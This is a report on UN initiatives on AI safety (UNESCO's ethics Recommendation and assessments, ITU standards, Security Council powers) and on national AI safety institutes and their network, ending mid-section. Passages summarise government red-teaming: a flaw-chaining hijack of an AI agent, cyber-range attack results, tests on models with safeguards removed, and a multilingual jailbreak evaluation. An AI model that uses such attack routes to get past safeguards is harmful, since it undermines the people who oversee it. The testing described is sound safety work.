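# UN initiatives on AI safety and trustworthiness, and how they relate to national AI safety institutes

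## What the UN can do and what an AI safety institute does

Governments deal with the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) through United Nations (UN) bodies and AI safety institutes, two sets of institutions that developed largely separately. The UN has produced ethics guidance, technical standards and resolutions on AI since 2017, and now has a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual meeting on AI governance. The institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced AI models, and most have no power to regulate. The British government founded the first in November 2023. A year later, ten institutes and government offices formed an international network outside the UN.

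The two have different legal powers and do different work from day to day. They also tend to mean different things by "safe".

### The UN's organs and their powers

Each of the 193 UN member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Under Article 10 of the United Nations Charter, the UN's founding treaty of 1945, the Assembly may discuss anything within the treaty's scope and "make recommendations" to its members. These recommendations are not binding, so a government can vote for a resolution on AI and do nothing about it at home without breaking any law. Resolutions still have political and moral weight, which *UN System, Explained* (2025), by the advocacy group Better World Campaign, attributes to the Assembly's universal membership. According to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, members adopt most resolutions without a vote, after negotiating the text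 in informal consultations. Wording that all 193 governments can accept tends to be general, including in texts on AI.

The Assembly has stronger powers over the UN's own affairs. It approves the budget and sets each member's share, and a member that falls two full years behind on its payments normally loses its vote. The Assembly can also create new bodies, such as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), which it created in 2025.

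Much of the drafting happens in the General Assembly's six Main Committees. Every member state sits on each of them, as UN News explained in *Here's what happens at the UN General Assembly* (2018), and the committees send draft resolutions to the full Assembly for decision. The First Committee handles disarmament and international security, the Second handles economic and financial matters, and the Third handles social questions and human rights. No single committee covers all of AI, so resolutions on autonomous weapons, the shortage of computing power in poor countries and biased hiring programs could each start in a different one.

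Among the UN's political organs, only the Security Council can impose obligations on states in matters of peace and security. It has fifteen members, and under Article 25 of the Charter every UN member agrees to carry out its decisions. To take enforcement action under Chapter VII, the Council first determines that a threat to the peace exists. It may then order measures short of force, such as cutting economic relations or communications, and may turn to military action if it considers those inadequate. A decision can bind states even if it does not cite Chapter VII, according to *In Hindsight* (2013) by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council.

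The Security Council could in principle treat a dangerous AI system as a threat to the peace, but any substantive decision needs nine votes, and each of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Most of the companies that develop advanced models are based in the United States or China. *AI explained*, a July 2026 UN News article by Daniel Dickinson on the Panel's preliminary report, puts the American share of the computing power behind the world's leading AI supercomputers at around three-quarters and the Chinese share at around 15 percent. Either government could veto a binding measure aimed at its own developers, and would probably do so.

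The Secretary-General runs the UN's staff and, under Article 99, may bring to the Security Council any matter they believe may threaten international peace. The Secretary-General may not take instructions from any government and has no authority to give governments orders. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (UN ODET), which the Assembly established on 1 January 2025, does much of the work on AI. According to UN ODET's *Who we are*, the office advises the UN's leadership on technology, brings governments, companies and researchers together to discuss policy, and tries to prevent duplicated work across the UN.

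The specialised agencies are more independent of the Assembly. States founded each one by a separate agreement, and each has its own members and governing bodies. The Assembly can make recommendations to them and examine their administrative budgets, but it does not run them. The two that matter most for AI are UNESCO, which covers education, science and culture, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets technical standards for communications networks. The ITU calls these standards "Recommendations" and describes them as non-binding. They become mandatory only where a state writes them into national law, but companies and governments mostly follow them because networks that use different standards may not connect.

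The incentive to follow standards may be weaker for AI. A telephone company that ignores a signalling standard cannot connect its customers to those of other companies, but a developer that ignores a standard for testing models for bias can still sell a working model.

None of these bodies has direct authority over a company either. The Charter creates duties for states, and Article 2 bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except for Chapter VII enforcement. To make a developer hand over a model for inspection, the Security Council would have to oblige governments to require it, while the General Assembly, the Secretary-General and the agencies could only request it.

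### What an AI safety institute is

Later institutes adopted much of the British institute's design. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists three jobs for the British institute: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, by the non-profit All Tech Is Human, defines institutes in general by the same three functions. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

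Ministers said the institute is "not a regulator", does not declare any system safe, and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one. They argued for putting the work inside government partly because most testing of the strongest models took place within the companies that built them, where outsiders could not verify the results, and partly because some tests that bear on national security need sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

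Burges Salmon's *AI Safety Institutes*, a law firm's summary of research by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the first wave of institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, as technical government institutions with a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The European Union's AI Office is the exception because it both evaluates models and enforces the EU's AI Act, as the comparison in CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* shows.

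A body without legal powers needs the developer's consent to see a model before the public does. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary agreements with the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and later attacked the released version. Its staff found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time, and under certain conditions it could have let an intruder control the systems the agent could reach in that session.

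This is a company's account of its own cooperation, so it unsurprisingly presents everyone involved favorably. It does show why a developer might agree to such tests when no law requires them, since the company learns about flaws from a friendly attacker. But a developer with something to hide can decline to be tested.

### One evaluation, step by step

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. One example is AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026.

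The institute first has to choose a model and get access to it. It concentrates on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes how staff used the computing power used in training as a rough guide to which models would be at the frontier. They tested some models before release and others afterwards.

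Next the evaluators choose a risk and work out how the harm would come about. The risk for Mythos Preview was cyberattack. An intruder who takes over a company's network has to find a way in, move from machine to machine and gain more control at each stage, so testing these skills separately measures only part of what an attack requires. AISI therefore set two kinds of task, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In the first, the model had to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In the second, it had to attack a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", where a complete attack takes 32 steps.

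Then they run the tasks. AISI gave Mythos Preview network access, told it to attack the simulated network, and allowed it ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the small units of text a model processes). The model completed the whole attack in three of the ten attempts and got through 22 of the 32 steps on average.

For comparison, AISI estimated that human professionals would need about 20 hours for the same attack. The next best model, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. On the hardest of the separate tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

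AISI's last step was to report its results and their limits. The simulated network had no defenders, and Mythos Preview was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system. AISI did advise organisations to install security updates and control access to their systems. Harder tests followed within months, and on 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened network in every completed run. However, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) noted that the models' safeguards were off and that no human or AI team was responding to the attack.

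AISI does not issue certificates after its evaluations. It wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for evaluators to give confident assurance that a system was safe. One reason is that a test measures only what the evaluators managed to draw out of the model. Better tools or a larger computing budget might draw out more, and AISI expected Mythos Preview to do better still with more than 100 million tokens. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot carry one out, though a successful attack shows that it can under the test conditions. Time also limits testing. In 2024 AISI planned a quick automated round that took a week or two, including the write-up, followed by deeper work only if that round found something worrying. The deeper work could last several weeks.

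### Two meanings of "safe"

The UN's standard phrase, "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, covers technical safety as well as human rights, fairness, transparency and economic development. This breadth has roots in the Charter, which commits the UN to development and to human rights "without distinction as to race, sex, language, or religion". Better World Campaign traces the Assembly's work on AI to a framework that UNESCO's members adopted in 2021, out of concern that the technology might deepen inequality, threaten rights or fuel division and violence. The Panel's list of risks, in Dickinson's summary, includes sexual deepfakes, disinformation, mental health and the energy use of data centres. It also includes loss of control, the Panel's term for a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

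The institutes mostly use "safety" or "security" to mean preventing severe harm from the most capable models. AISI prioritizes risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and those that the most advanced capabilities make worse. It therefore focuses on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, criminal misuse and systems that act on their own.

The British institute started with a somewhat broader scope, and its founding paper included plans to test for biased outputs and systemic discrimination. According to the Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, observers took its 2025 name change as a sign that it would drop such questions. They were partly right. AISI has since published studies of chatbots and voters, models that flatter their users, and productivity at work, but no title on its list up to October 2026 concerns discrimination.

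Suppose an employer buys a program that ranks job applicants, and it gives women lower scores than equally qualified men. The software may be ten years old and simple. It harms many people slightly, and most of them never find out. To detect the fault, someone has to compare the scores of men and women among real applicants, and then apply the country's employment law. This is clearly untrustworthy AI in the UN's terms, but it falls largely outside AISI's criteria because it doesn't threaten national security or depend on advanced capabilities.

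AISI would immediately test a model that can break into company networks. A country whose hospitals could be targeted has good reason to care about the result, and the UN's phrase covers this risk too. But a model that passes every cyber test, or has no hacking ability at all, can still rank women below men.

Two officials can agree that "AI must be safe" and have different software in mind. A labour ministry that asks for help with AI safety may want an audit of hiring programs, and an institute that offers help may send experts in network intrusion. The UN's term is broader, covering most of what concerns the institutes along with much that concerns many UN members but falls outside the institutes' term. A government can sign up to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in good faith and fund work on only one part of it.

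Most of the UN's 193 members have no AI safety institute and learn about the strongest models largely from tests that others run. The institutes have no mandate to speak for those countries. The UN and the institutes might therefore complement each other. They might also duplicate work, if both review the same evidence for the same governments, or compete for scarce experts and money and for the right to say what counts as safe.

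## UN agencies on AI ethics and technical standards, from 2017

UN agencies were working on AI well before Britain opened the first safety institute. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, held its first AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2017, and in 2019 member states asked UNESCO to draft a common text on the ethics of AI. The agencies produced principles and technical standards that governments and companies could choose to adopt, and did not test frontier models. The value of their work therefore depends on how many adopted the principles and standards, and what changed as a result.

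### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO's General Conference, where each of the 193 member states had one vote, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November 2021. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, could not vote on the text because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and did not rejoin until 2023.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) states that member states apply it "on a voluntary basis". UNESCO's constitution, however, requires members to put each recommendation before their competent authorities within a year and to report on what they have done about it. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, promised at the adoption to ask for regular reports, according to Global Issues' *193 countries adopt the first global agreement* (2021).

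The text sets out four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. It then lists ten principles: proportionality and doing no harm, safety and security, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency and explainability, responsibility and accountability, public awareness, and governance that involves many parties and adapts to new technology. It also recommends what governments should do in eleven policy areas, including data and health.

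Some of the provisions are specific. They say that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour. Humans should generally make life-and-death decisions. People should know when an algorithm has informed a decision about them, and if the decision affects their rights, they should be able to learn the reasons and make their case to someone who can review it. Governments should not give AI systems legal personality, so that a person or company is always responsible for any harm.

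Other parts of the text leave nearly all the interpretation to the reader. Under the safety principle, those who build and use AI should avoid "unwanted harms", but UNESCO set no threshold for acceptable risk. It also acknowledged that the principles can conflict, for instance when explaining a decision would expose someone's private data. It left officials to judge what is proportionate to the aims in each case, so two governments could apply the text sincerely and reach opposite decisions.

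Paragraph 64 of UNESCO's recommendation comes closest to the later work of the safety institutes. It calls on states and international organisations to develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", so that assessors can judge a system objectively. Under another provision, developers should test systems that may threaten human rights before selling them, in real-world conditions if necessary. UNESCO did not create a laboratory to do this work. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include a ten-year-old hiring program as well as a frontier model.

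### Assessing a country

The Recommendation committed UNESCO to developing two tools, which it launched in Prague in December 2022. The Readiness Assessment Methodology is for assessing a country, and the Ethical Impact Assessment is for assessing a single AI system.

UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) is a long questionnaire with legal, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical parts. Researchers can fill in some answers from existing databases, such as the share of people with electricity or the distance to the nearest data centre. Other answers require judgement. If a country has a national AI strategy, researchers record whether it has a budget and a detailed plan, and whether anyone has assessed how well it works. They also record whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in public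 services.

The process usually takes these steps:

1. UNESCO and the government agree to carry out an assessment.
2. UNESCO seeks support from senior politicians and sets up a national team of officials, academics, civil society groups and companies.
3. A local consultant may coordinate the team and put its answers together.
4. UNESCO trains the team at a public launch.
5. The team may meet again halfway through to deal with missing information, sometimes with help from the senior officials who can open doors at other ministries.
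6. A wider group comments on a draft report.
7. UNESCO publishes the final report with a roadmap, and the country can repeat the exercise later.

UNESCO does not rank the countries. That probably makes governments more willing to take part, but it also removes one source of pressure to improve. The ministry responsible for AI normally sits on the national team, so it helps assess its own work. None of the questionnaire's headings covers testing AI models, so a country could do well on it without being able to evaluate a frontier model.

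### Assessing a system

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is designed mainly for government officials who want to buy AI systems, such as those at a labour ministry looking for a program to rank job applicants.

The ministry first describes the program and its users, and states whether applicants can opt out or challenge a result. It explains why it prefers software to a non-algorithmic method, and checks that nobody could easily adapt the program for social scoring or mass surveillance. It names the person with final authority over the project and plans how to consult the people affected, in this case the applicants.

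The second half covers the principles one at a time. For fairness, the questions include whether anyone has tested the algorithm on different groups, whether its accuracy differed between them, and whether the data reflect the people it will be used on. The ministry then lists possible harms and rates each by severity, number of people affected, duration, likelihood, and how far the damage could be repaired. It also states in advance what would make it switch the program off immediately.

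A buyer often cannot answer these questions, because the supplier trained the program and holds the data. UNESCO therefore suggests sending some of the questions to bidders. The ministry can compare the replies when it chooses a supplier and write requirements into the contract. This gives companies that would otherwise ignore a UNESCO text a commercial reason to respond to it. If the supplier breaks a promise in the contract, the ministry can take it to court.

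The impact assessment's weakness is that it relies on answers from a company that wants the sale. AISI runs its own tests, whereas a ministry using the assessment only asks whether tests have been run. The ministry may miss a careless answer unless it demands the data or commissions an audit. UNESCO encourages governments to publish completed assessments, which would let outsiders check them, but it cannot require this.

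### Chile's assessment and what followed

Chile was the first country to complete a readiness assessment and publish the report. A Chilean consulting firm did the work with the science ministry in under a year, according to Índice Latam. More than 300 people took part in the consultation, over 200 of them at meetings in six regions.

UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023) found that the country had good internet access and a national AI policy dating from 2021, but that its data protection and cybersecurity laws were out of date. Chile had no rules for government purchases of AI and no mechanism for compensating people harmed by AI systems. It also lacked data centres and computing power, and its public spending on research and development was 0.34 percent of GDP in 2020, low for an OECD member. UNESCO recommended that Chile speed up its data protection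 and cybersecurity bills, add ethical requirements to public purchasing, and update the national policy.

On 2 May 2024 President Gabriel Boric's government presented an updated policy and an AI bill at the presidential palace, with Azoulay attending. UNESCO (2024) announced that Chile had done so "following" its recommendations. This seems fair for the policy, since the new version drew on the opinions of the 300 people consulted through UNESCO's method, as Marca Chile (2024), the country's promotion agency, noted.

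The evidence that UNESCO influenced Chile's laws is weaker. Congress dealt with the data protection and cybersecurity laws in its last term, according to La Tercera's *Entre Thiel y el Papa*, but both were already on the agenda when UNESCO recommended urgency. The AI bill takes its main idea, heavier duties for riskier systems, from the European Union's AI Act, as CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* explained. It has four levels of risk and would ban social scoring, which UNESCO's text also opposes, but the European law is the more obvious source. The legislation also dates back to an April 2023 proposal, made before Boric's government presented its own version.

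After the government changed, President José Antonio Kast's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, announced a replacement text. It would drop the four risk levels and the AI-specific penalties in favour of technical standards, voluntary certification and voluntary audits, according to La Tercera's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*. Rodrigo Durán, who manages Chile's national AI centre, told the newspaper that the European model was too heavy for Latin America. Gonzalo Álvarez, a specialist in technology law, warned that flexibility must not become a legal vacuum.

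The replacement had still not arrived on 26 October 2026, when a Senate committee approved the older bill in general, agreeing that there should be a law but leaving its contents for later. The senators provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments. Gandolfi (2026), in *Ley de IA en Chile*, cautioned against mistaking the vote for a finished regulation.

Chile is one of UNESCO's favourite examples, and it probably shows the assessment method at its best. The assessment gave a willing government a list of gaps and a reason to act on some of them, but it provided no way to hold the next government to the same approach.

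### How far the assessments have spread

Counts of participating countries differ. At its forum in Riyadh in September 2026, UNESCO presented an analysis of 55 finished country reports, covering just over a quarter of its members. TG&VN's *UNESCO giới thiệu ba công cụ mới về đạo đức AI*, a Vietnamese press article, reported that 58 countries were using the questionnaire and 77 were working with UNESCO on AI policy or skills. Other accounts conflate these two groups. For example, Laotian Times' *Laos Develops National AI Strategy Guided by UNESCO Ethics Framework* (2026) gives 77 as the number using the assessment tools. The figure of 55 is the best guide to how many countries have finished.

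Laos plans to base its first national AI strategy on the results. In India's report, which followed consultations with more than 600 experts, UNESCO proposed that the country's AI Safety Institute map AI risks across the economy and develop a shared classification of harms, according to Hindustan Times' *UNESCO report urges India to review AI risks, environmental impact*. A collection of real incidents could support this work. It would be a sensible division of labour for a UN agency to identify the gap and a national institute to do the technical work, but so far this is only a recommendation.

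Like UNESCO, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) assesses countries. It had completed 26 assessments by July 2026, with ten more under way, according to its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026). The two agencies' questionnaires need not duplicate each other, since UNDP's study concentrates on countries that are already adopting AI, but a small ministry may well have to answer similar questions twice.

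Since 2023 UNESCO has worked with the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure, with support from the European Commission, to prepare national authorities to supervise AI. Unlike safety institutes, these authorities check whether companies obey the law, often for ordinary products such as medical software or hiring programs, and can usually impose penalties. Many are existing regulators with little experience of AI, so training and shared methods may help them more than additional principles would.

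In July 2025 the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO again, effective at the end of December 2026. This changes little in law, because the Recommendation was never binding on members. But it ends the American duty to report and removes the source of about 8 percent of UNESCO's budget. Assessments depend on available funding, and a private foundation paid for Chile's, so some countries may have to wait longer. UNESCO will also have less standing with American companies. Under the Recommendation, developers from countries with ethical standards should respect those standards when they sell to countries without any.

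### ITU's summits and the force of a voluntary standard

ITU's AI for Good summit, a combined conference and exhibition, has grown a great deal since 2017. ITU organised the July 2025 summit with 53 other UN bodies, and it drew more than ten thousand participants from around 170 countries, according to *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025). The co-chairs led a day of governance talks there and concluded that AI needs technical standards, benchmarks and audit protocols. The statement was their own summary and did not bind governments. The 2026 summit, held in the same week as the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, included the first meeting of a new AI for Good Global Commission. The commission called for action on trust and equal access, according to IISD (2026), a research institute that reports on UN meetings.

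ITU develops its standards separately, in expert groups that meet throughout the year. It cooperates with two bodies outside the UN, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which have had a joint subcommittee on AI since 2017. One of the subcommittee's standards, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and independent auditors can certify that companies meet it.

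So many organisations now write AI standards that a ministry may not know which ones exist. The Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts, proposed an AI Standards Exchange in 2024 to bring them together. ITU launched a searchable database under that name with ISO, IEC and other partners in 2025. The database does not show which of two competing standards is better.

A voluntary standard can become hard to avoid in several ways, the simplest of which is purchasing. If a labour ministry accepts bids only from suppliers certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard becomes compulsory for anyone who wants that contract. If enough large buyers do the same, suppliers will probably seek certification before a buyer requires it.

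Lawmakers can also attach legal benefits to following a standard. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer of a high-risk system who follows the European standards officially approved for the purpose is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. A developer who uses another method must show that it is good enough. Chile's replacement plan includes the possibility of automatically recognising international certifications, according to Diario Financiero's *Gobierno ingresará proyecto para sustituir la propuesta de regulación*. A standard written by a committee in Geneva could then help a company satisfy Chilean rules, even if no Chilean expert had worked on it.

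World trade law also requires members of the World Trade Organization to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulations' aims. This general rule makes it important who sits on the committees that write the standards. UNESCO counts more than 2,000 experts from 163 countries in the wider ISO and IEC committee on information technology, but a country may be represented and still lack the specialists to influence a draft. UNESCO advised Chile to take a larger part in international standard-setting.

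Procurement and regulation can make companies follow a standard, but they cannot improve its content. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages its AI work, so a certified supplier could follow every procedure and still sell a biased hiring program if its own tests were poor. To guard against this, the buyer would need a standard that specifies how to test the program and what result counts as a failure. Paragraph 64 of the Recommendation called for such standards, which are harder to agree on than management standards.

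### The UN's own AI and human rights law

In September 2022 the heads of UN organisations, meeting as the Chief Executives Board, endorsed ten principles for the UN's own use of AI. The principles build on UNESCO's Recommendation and include a defined purpose, proportionality, human oversight and accountability. Under them, a relief agency that wants software to help decide which families receive aid should establish that it needs the software and keep a person responsible for the decision. The UN has less excuse for failing to follow these principles because executive heads can instruct their own staff.

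The UN human rights office bases its approach to AI on treaties that already bind the states that ratified them. In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a ban on AI uses that cannot comply with human rights law, and a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights until adequate safeguards exist. States did not adopt a general moratorium. Relying on existing treaties still has an advantage over writing new principles, because a state that has ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women must already act against such discrimination in hiring, whether by a manager or a program. The office's B-Tech project similarly applies the UN's voluntary guiding principles on business and human rights to technology companies.

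### What soft law has changed

Lawyers call texts such as the Recommendation "soft law", meaning rules that states agree on without making them binding. Critics object that governments can vote for such texts without giving anything up and that nobody can show what the texts have achieved. Some of this criticism comes from within the UN and from UNESCO's partners. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes implementation of the Recommendation as still at an early stage and notes that concepts such as fairness remain open to interpretation. Lim Woo-hyung of LG AI Research, which built an online ethics course with UNESCO, said in July 2026 that there was a consensus on ethical AI and that "what's missing is the practice", as quoted in FE News' *UNESCO launches first free course on Coursera*.

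UNESCO responds that the Recommendation was always meant to lead to national law. In its foreword to the readiness tool, it calls industry self-regulation insufficient. The Recommendation asks governments for "strong enforcement mechanisms" and envisages norms developing into laws over time. UNESCO also reported in its review of 2024 that it had helped 60 member states bring the principles into their laws and policies.

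That is a reasonable defence of the method, but the figures measure activity. They do not show how many of those 60 states passed a law they would not otherwise have passed, or whether fewer people suffered discrimination afterwards. Comparing countries that completed an assessment with countries that did not would be only a partial test, because governments volunteer for assessments, and those that do are likely to care more about AI ethics already. Chile, for example, had a national AI policy two years before its report came out.

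In 2021 UNESCO offered to develop a method for evaluating whether AI ethics policies work, before and after governments adopt them. In Riyadh it presented a second version of the readiness tool, a guide to AI and the environment, and the analysis of the 55 reports. All three may be useful to a ministry, but none measures whether a policy reduced harm. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) quoted UNESCO's deputy head, Asa Regner, saying governance "struggles to keep pace" with AI.

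UNESCO already has the means for a better test, because it designed the readiness assessment for countries to repeat and keeps the documents from the first round. A second assessment would show which gaps a country had closed, and interviews with officials and legislators could help establish whether the first report contributed. Chile, whose report is now three years old, would be an obvious place to start.

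## National AI safety institutes and their network, from 2023

In 2023, the British government set out to test the most advanced AI models itself. On 1 and 2 November it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and Chile, signed the Bletchley Declaration. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets "AI safety" in the declaration as research on evaluating, preventing and mitigating the risks of systems at or beyond the state of the art.

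Britain and the United States announced institutes at the summit. Japan and Singapore followed in early 2024, as did the EU with its AI Office, and Canada and South Korea announced plans for their own. At first the institutes cooperated in pairs. The American and British institutes signed a memorandum in April 2024, the American institute began a dialogue with the AI Office on joint evaluation tools, and Britain made arrangements with Canada and France. Pairwise agreements become laborious as the number of institutes grows, since ten institutes would need 45 to cover every pair.

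At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent on the science of AI safety, and Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched a network of institutes. As CSIS noted, the signatories did not define specific goals. They wrote only that cooperation "may include" such things as sharing information and developing evaluations together.

The United States chaired the network's first meeting, held in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's first priorities were the risks of synthetic content such as deepfakes, testing foundation models (large general-purpose models), and risk assessment for advanced systems, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). Governments and other funders pledged more than $11 million for research. This included $3.8 million from USAID, the American aid agency,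 which the Trump administration closed the following year.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out four areas of work in its mission statement: research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The members qualified each with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so they took on no firm duties.

### Who belongs to the Network

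The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Despite the network's name, several members had no safety institute yet in 2024. France had an evaluation programme run by two public research bodies, and later set up its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA). Australia announced an institute in November 2025. For an earlier joint test, it had relied on outside experts, including the national science agency and three private organisations, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

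Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but did not join the network in their own right. Kenya filled the last place and is the only African member. No country in Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia is a member.

China is the most important country missing from the Network, since its companies build the strongest models outside the United States. It signed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul statement from which the Network grew, and in November 2024 it had no comparable institute to send. Politics would probably have kept it out anyway, since a Chinese institute could hardly share the aims that American organisations have stated for the Network. CSIS recommended the Network partly as a way to extend American leadership in AI governance. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US centre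 described its own participation as a way to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

In February 2025, Chinese organisations presented the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris, alongside the AI Action Summit. It is a coalition of existing universities and research bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Chinese experts use it to represent the country in discussions with foreign institutes.

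The Americans can still test many Chinese models, because the developers often release the weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. The US centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Testers don't need the developer's agreement, but the developer has no obligation to explain anything or fix what they find.

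In January 2025, India's government announced an AI safety institute that distributes its work among universities and other partners. The institute is not a member of the Network, although the Network's members arranged to meet in India during the AI Impact Summit of February 2026.

### Five institutions compared

| Body | Where it sits | Power over developers | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None; companies give access voluntarily | Tests frontier models for severe risks; coordinates the Network |
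| US centre | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | None; companies sign voluntary agreements | Tests models for national security risks; assesses Chinese models |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Supervises developers; evaluates models |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None | Writes guidance for companies |
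| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University | None | Tests models and agents across languages |

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. That month the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the Trump administration's priorities. Developers frequently give it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This makes sense for national security testing, because testers learn little about a model's knowledge of nerve agents if it refuses to discuss them, and an attacker might find a way around the refusal.

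Other parts of the government supply specialist knowledge. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group called TRAINS, which started in November 2024 with experts from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. It had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. The agreements with developers also allow testing in classified environments, so the public may never learn some of the results.

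The American centre receives $10 million a year for this work, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The United States has most of the leading developers but spends far less on testing than Britain does, though the American centre can draw on staff and laboratories that other agencies pay for.

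The Japanese institute has concentrated more on helping companies manage AI. For example, Japan AISI published a guide to AI incidents based on the assumption that some will happen whatever a company does. Existing frameworks for computer incidents do not cover cases where nobody can see why a system made a decision. In such cases, a company may not know how far the damage extends and may shut down far more than it needs to. In the guide, the institute therefore asks whether staff can observe what an AI system is doing and contain it.

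The EU AI Office draws its legal powers from the AI Act. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must document them, and those behind the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model is among the most powerful if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Companies can show they comply by following a code of practice, which the Act required by 2 May 2025 and the Commission published that July. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these powers took effect in August 2026.

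The Network matters more than its mission statement suggests, because the AI Office can use any testing method its members agree on when it supervises companies. CSIS pointed out in 2024 that almost all of these companies were American, and saw this as a reason for the United States to keep taking part. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US centre also has instructions to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so the AI Office regulates companies that the US centre has a duty to protect from such regulation.

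### The pilot and the language exercise

The Network has published three joint testing exercises. Their main purpose was to find out how institutes in different countries could test the same thing and get comparable results.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot in November 2024. They tested Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on whether it invented facts when working from a given text, and on its abilities in several languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which studied who did what in all three exercises, found no record of an African institution taking part in that analysis.

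Singapore led the next exercise, which tested whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes how the institutes translated 699 English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though they only partly covered some of these languages. The prompts concerned privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore then ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another AI model and native speakers at the institutes judged whether each answer was acceptable.

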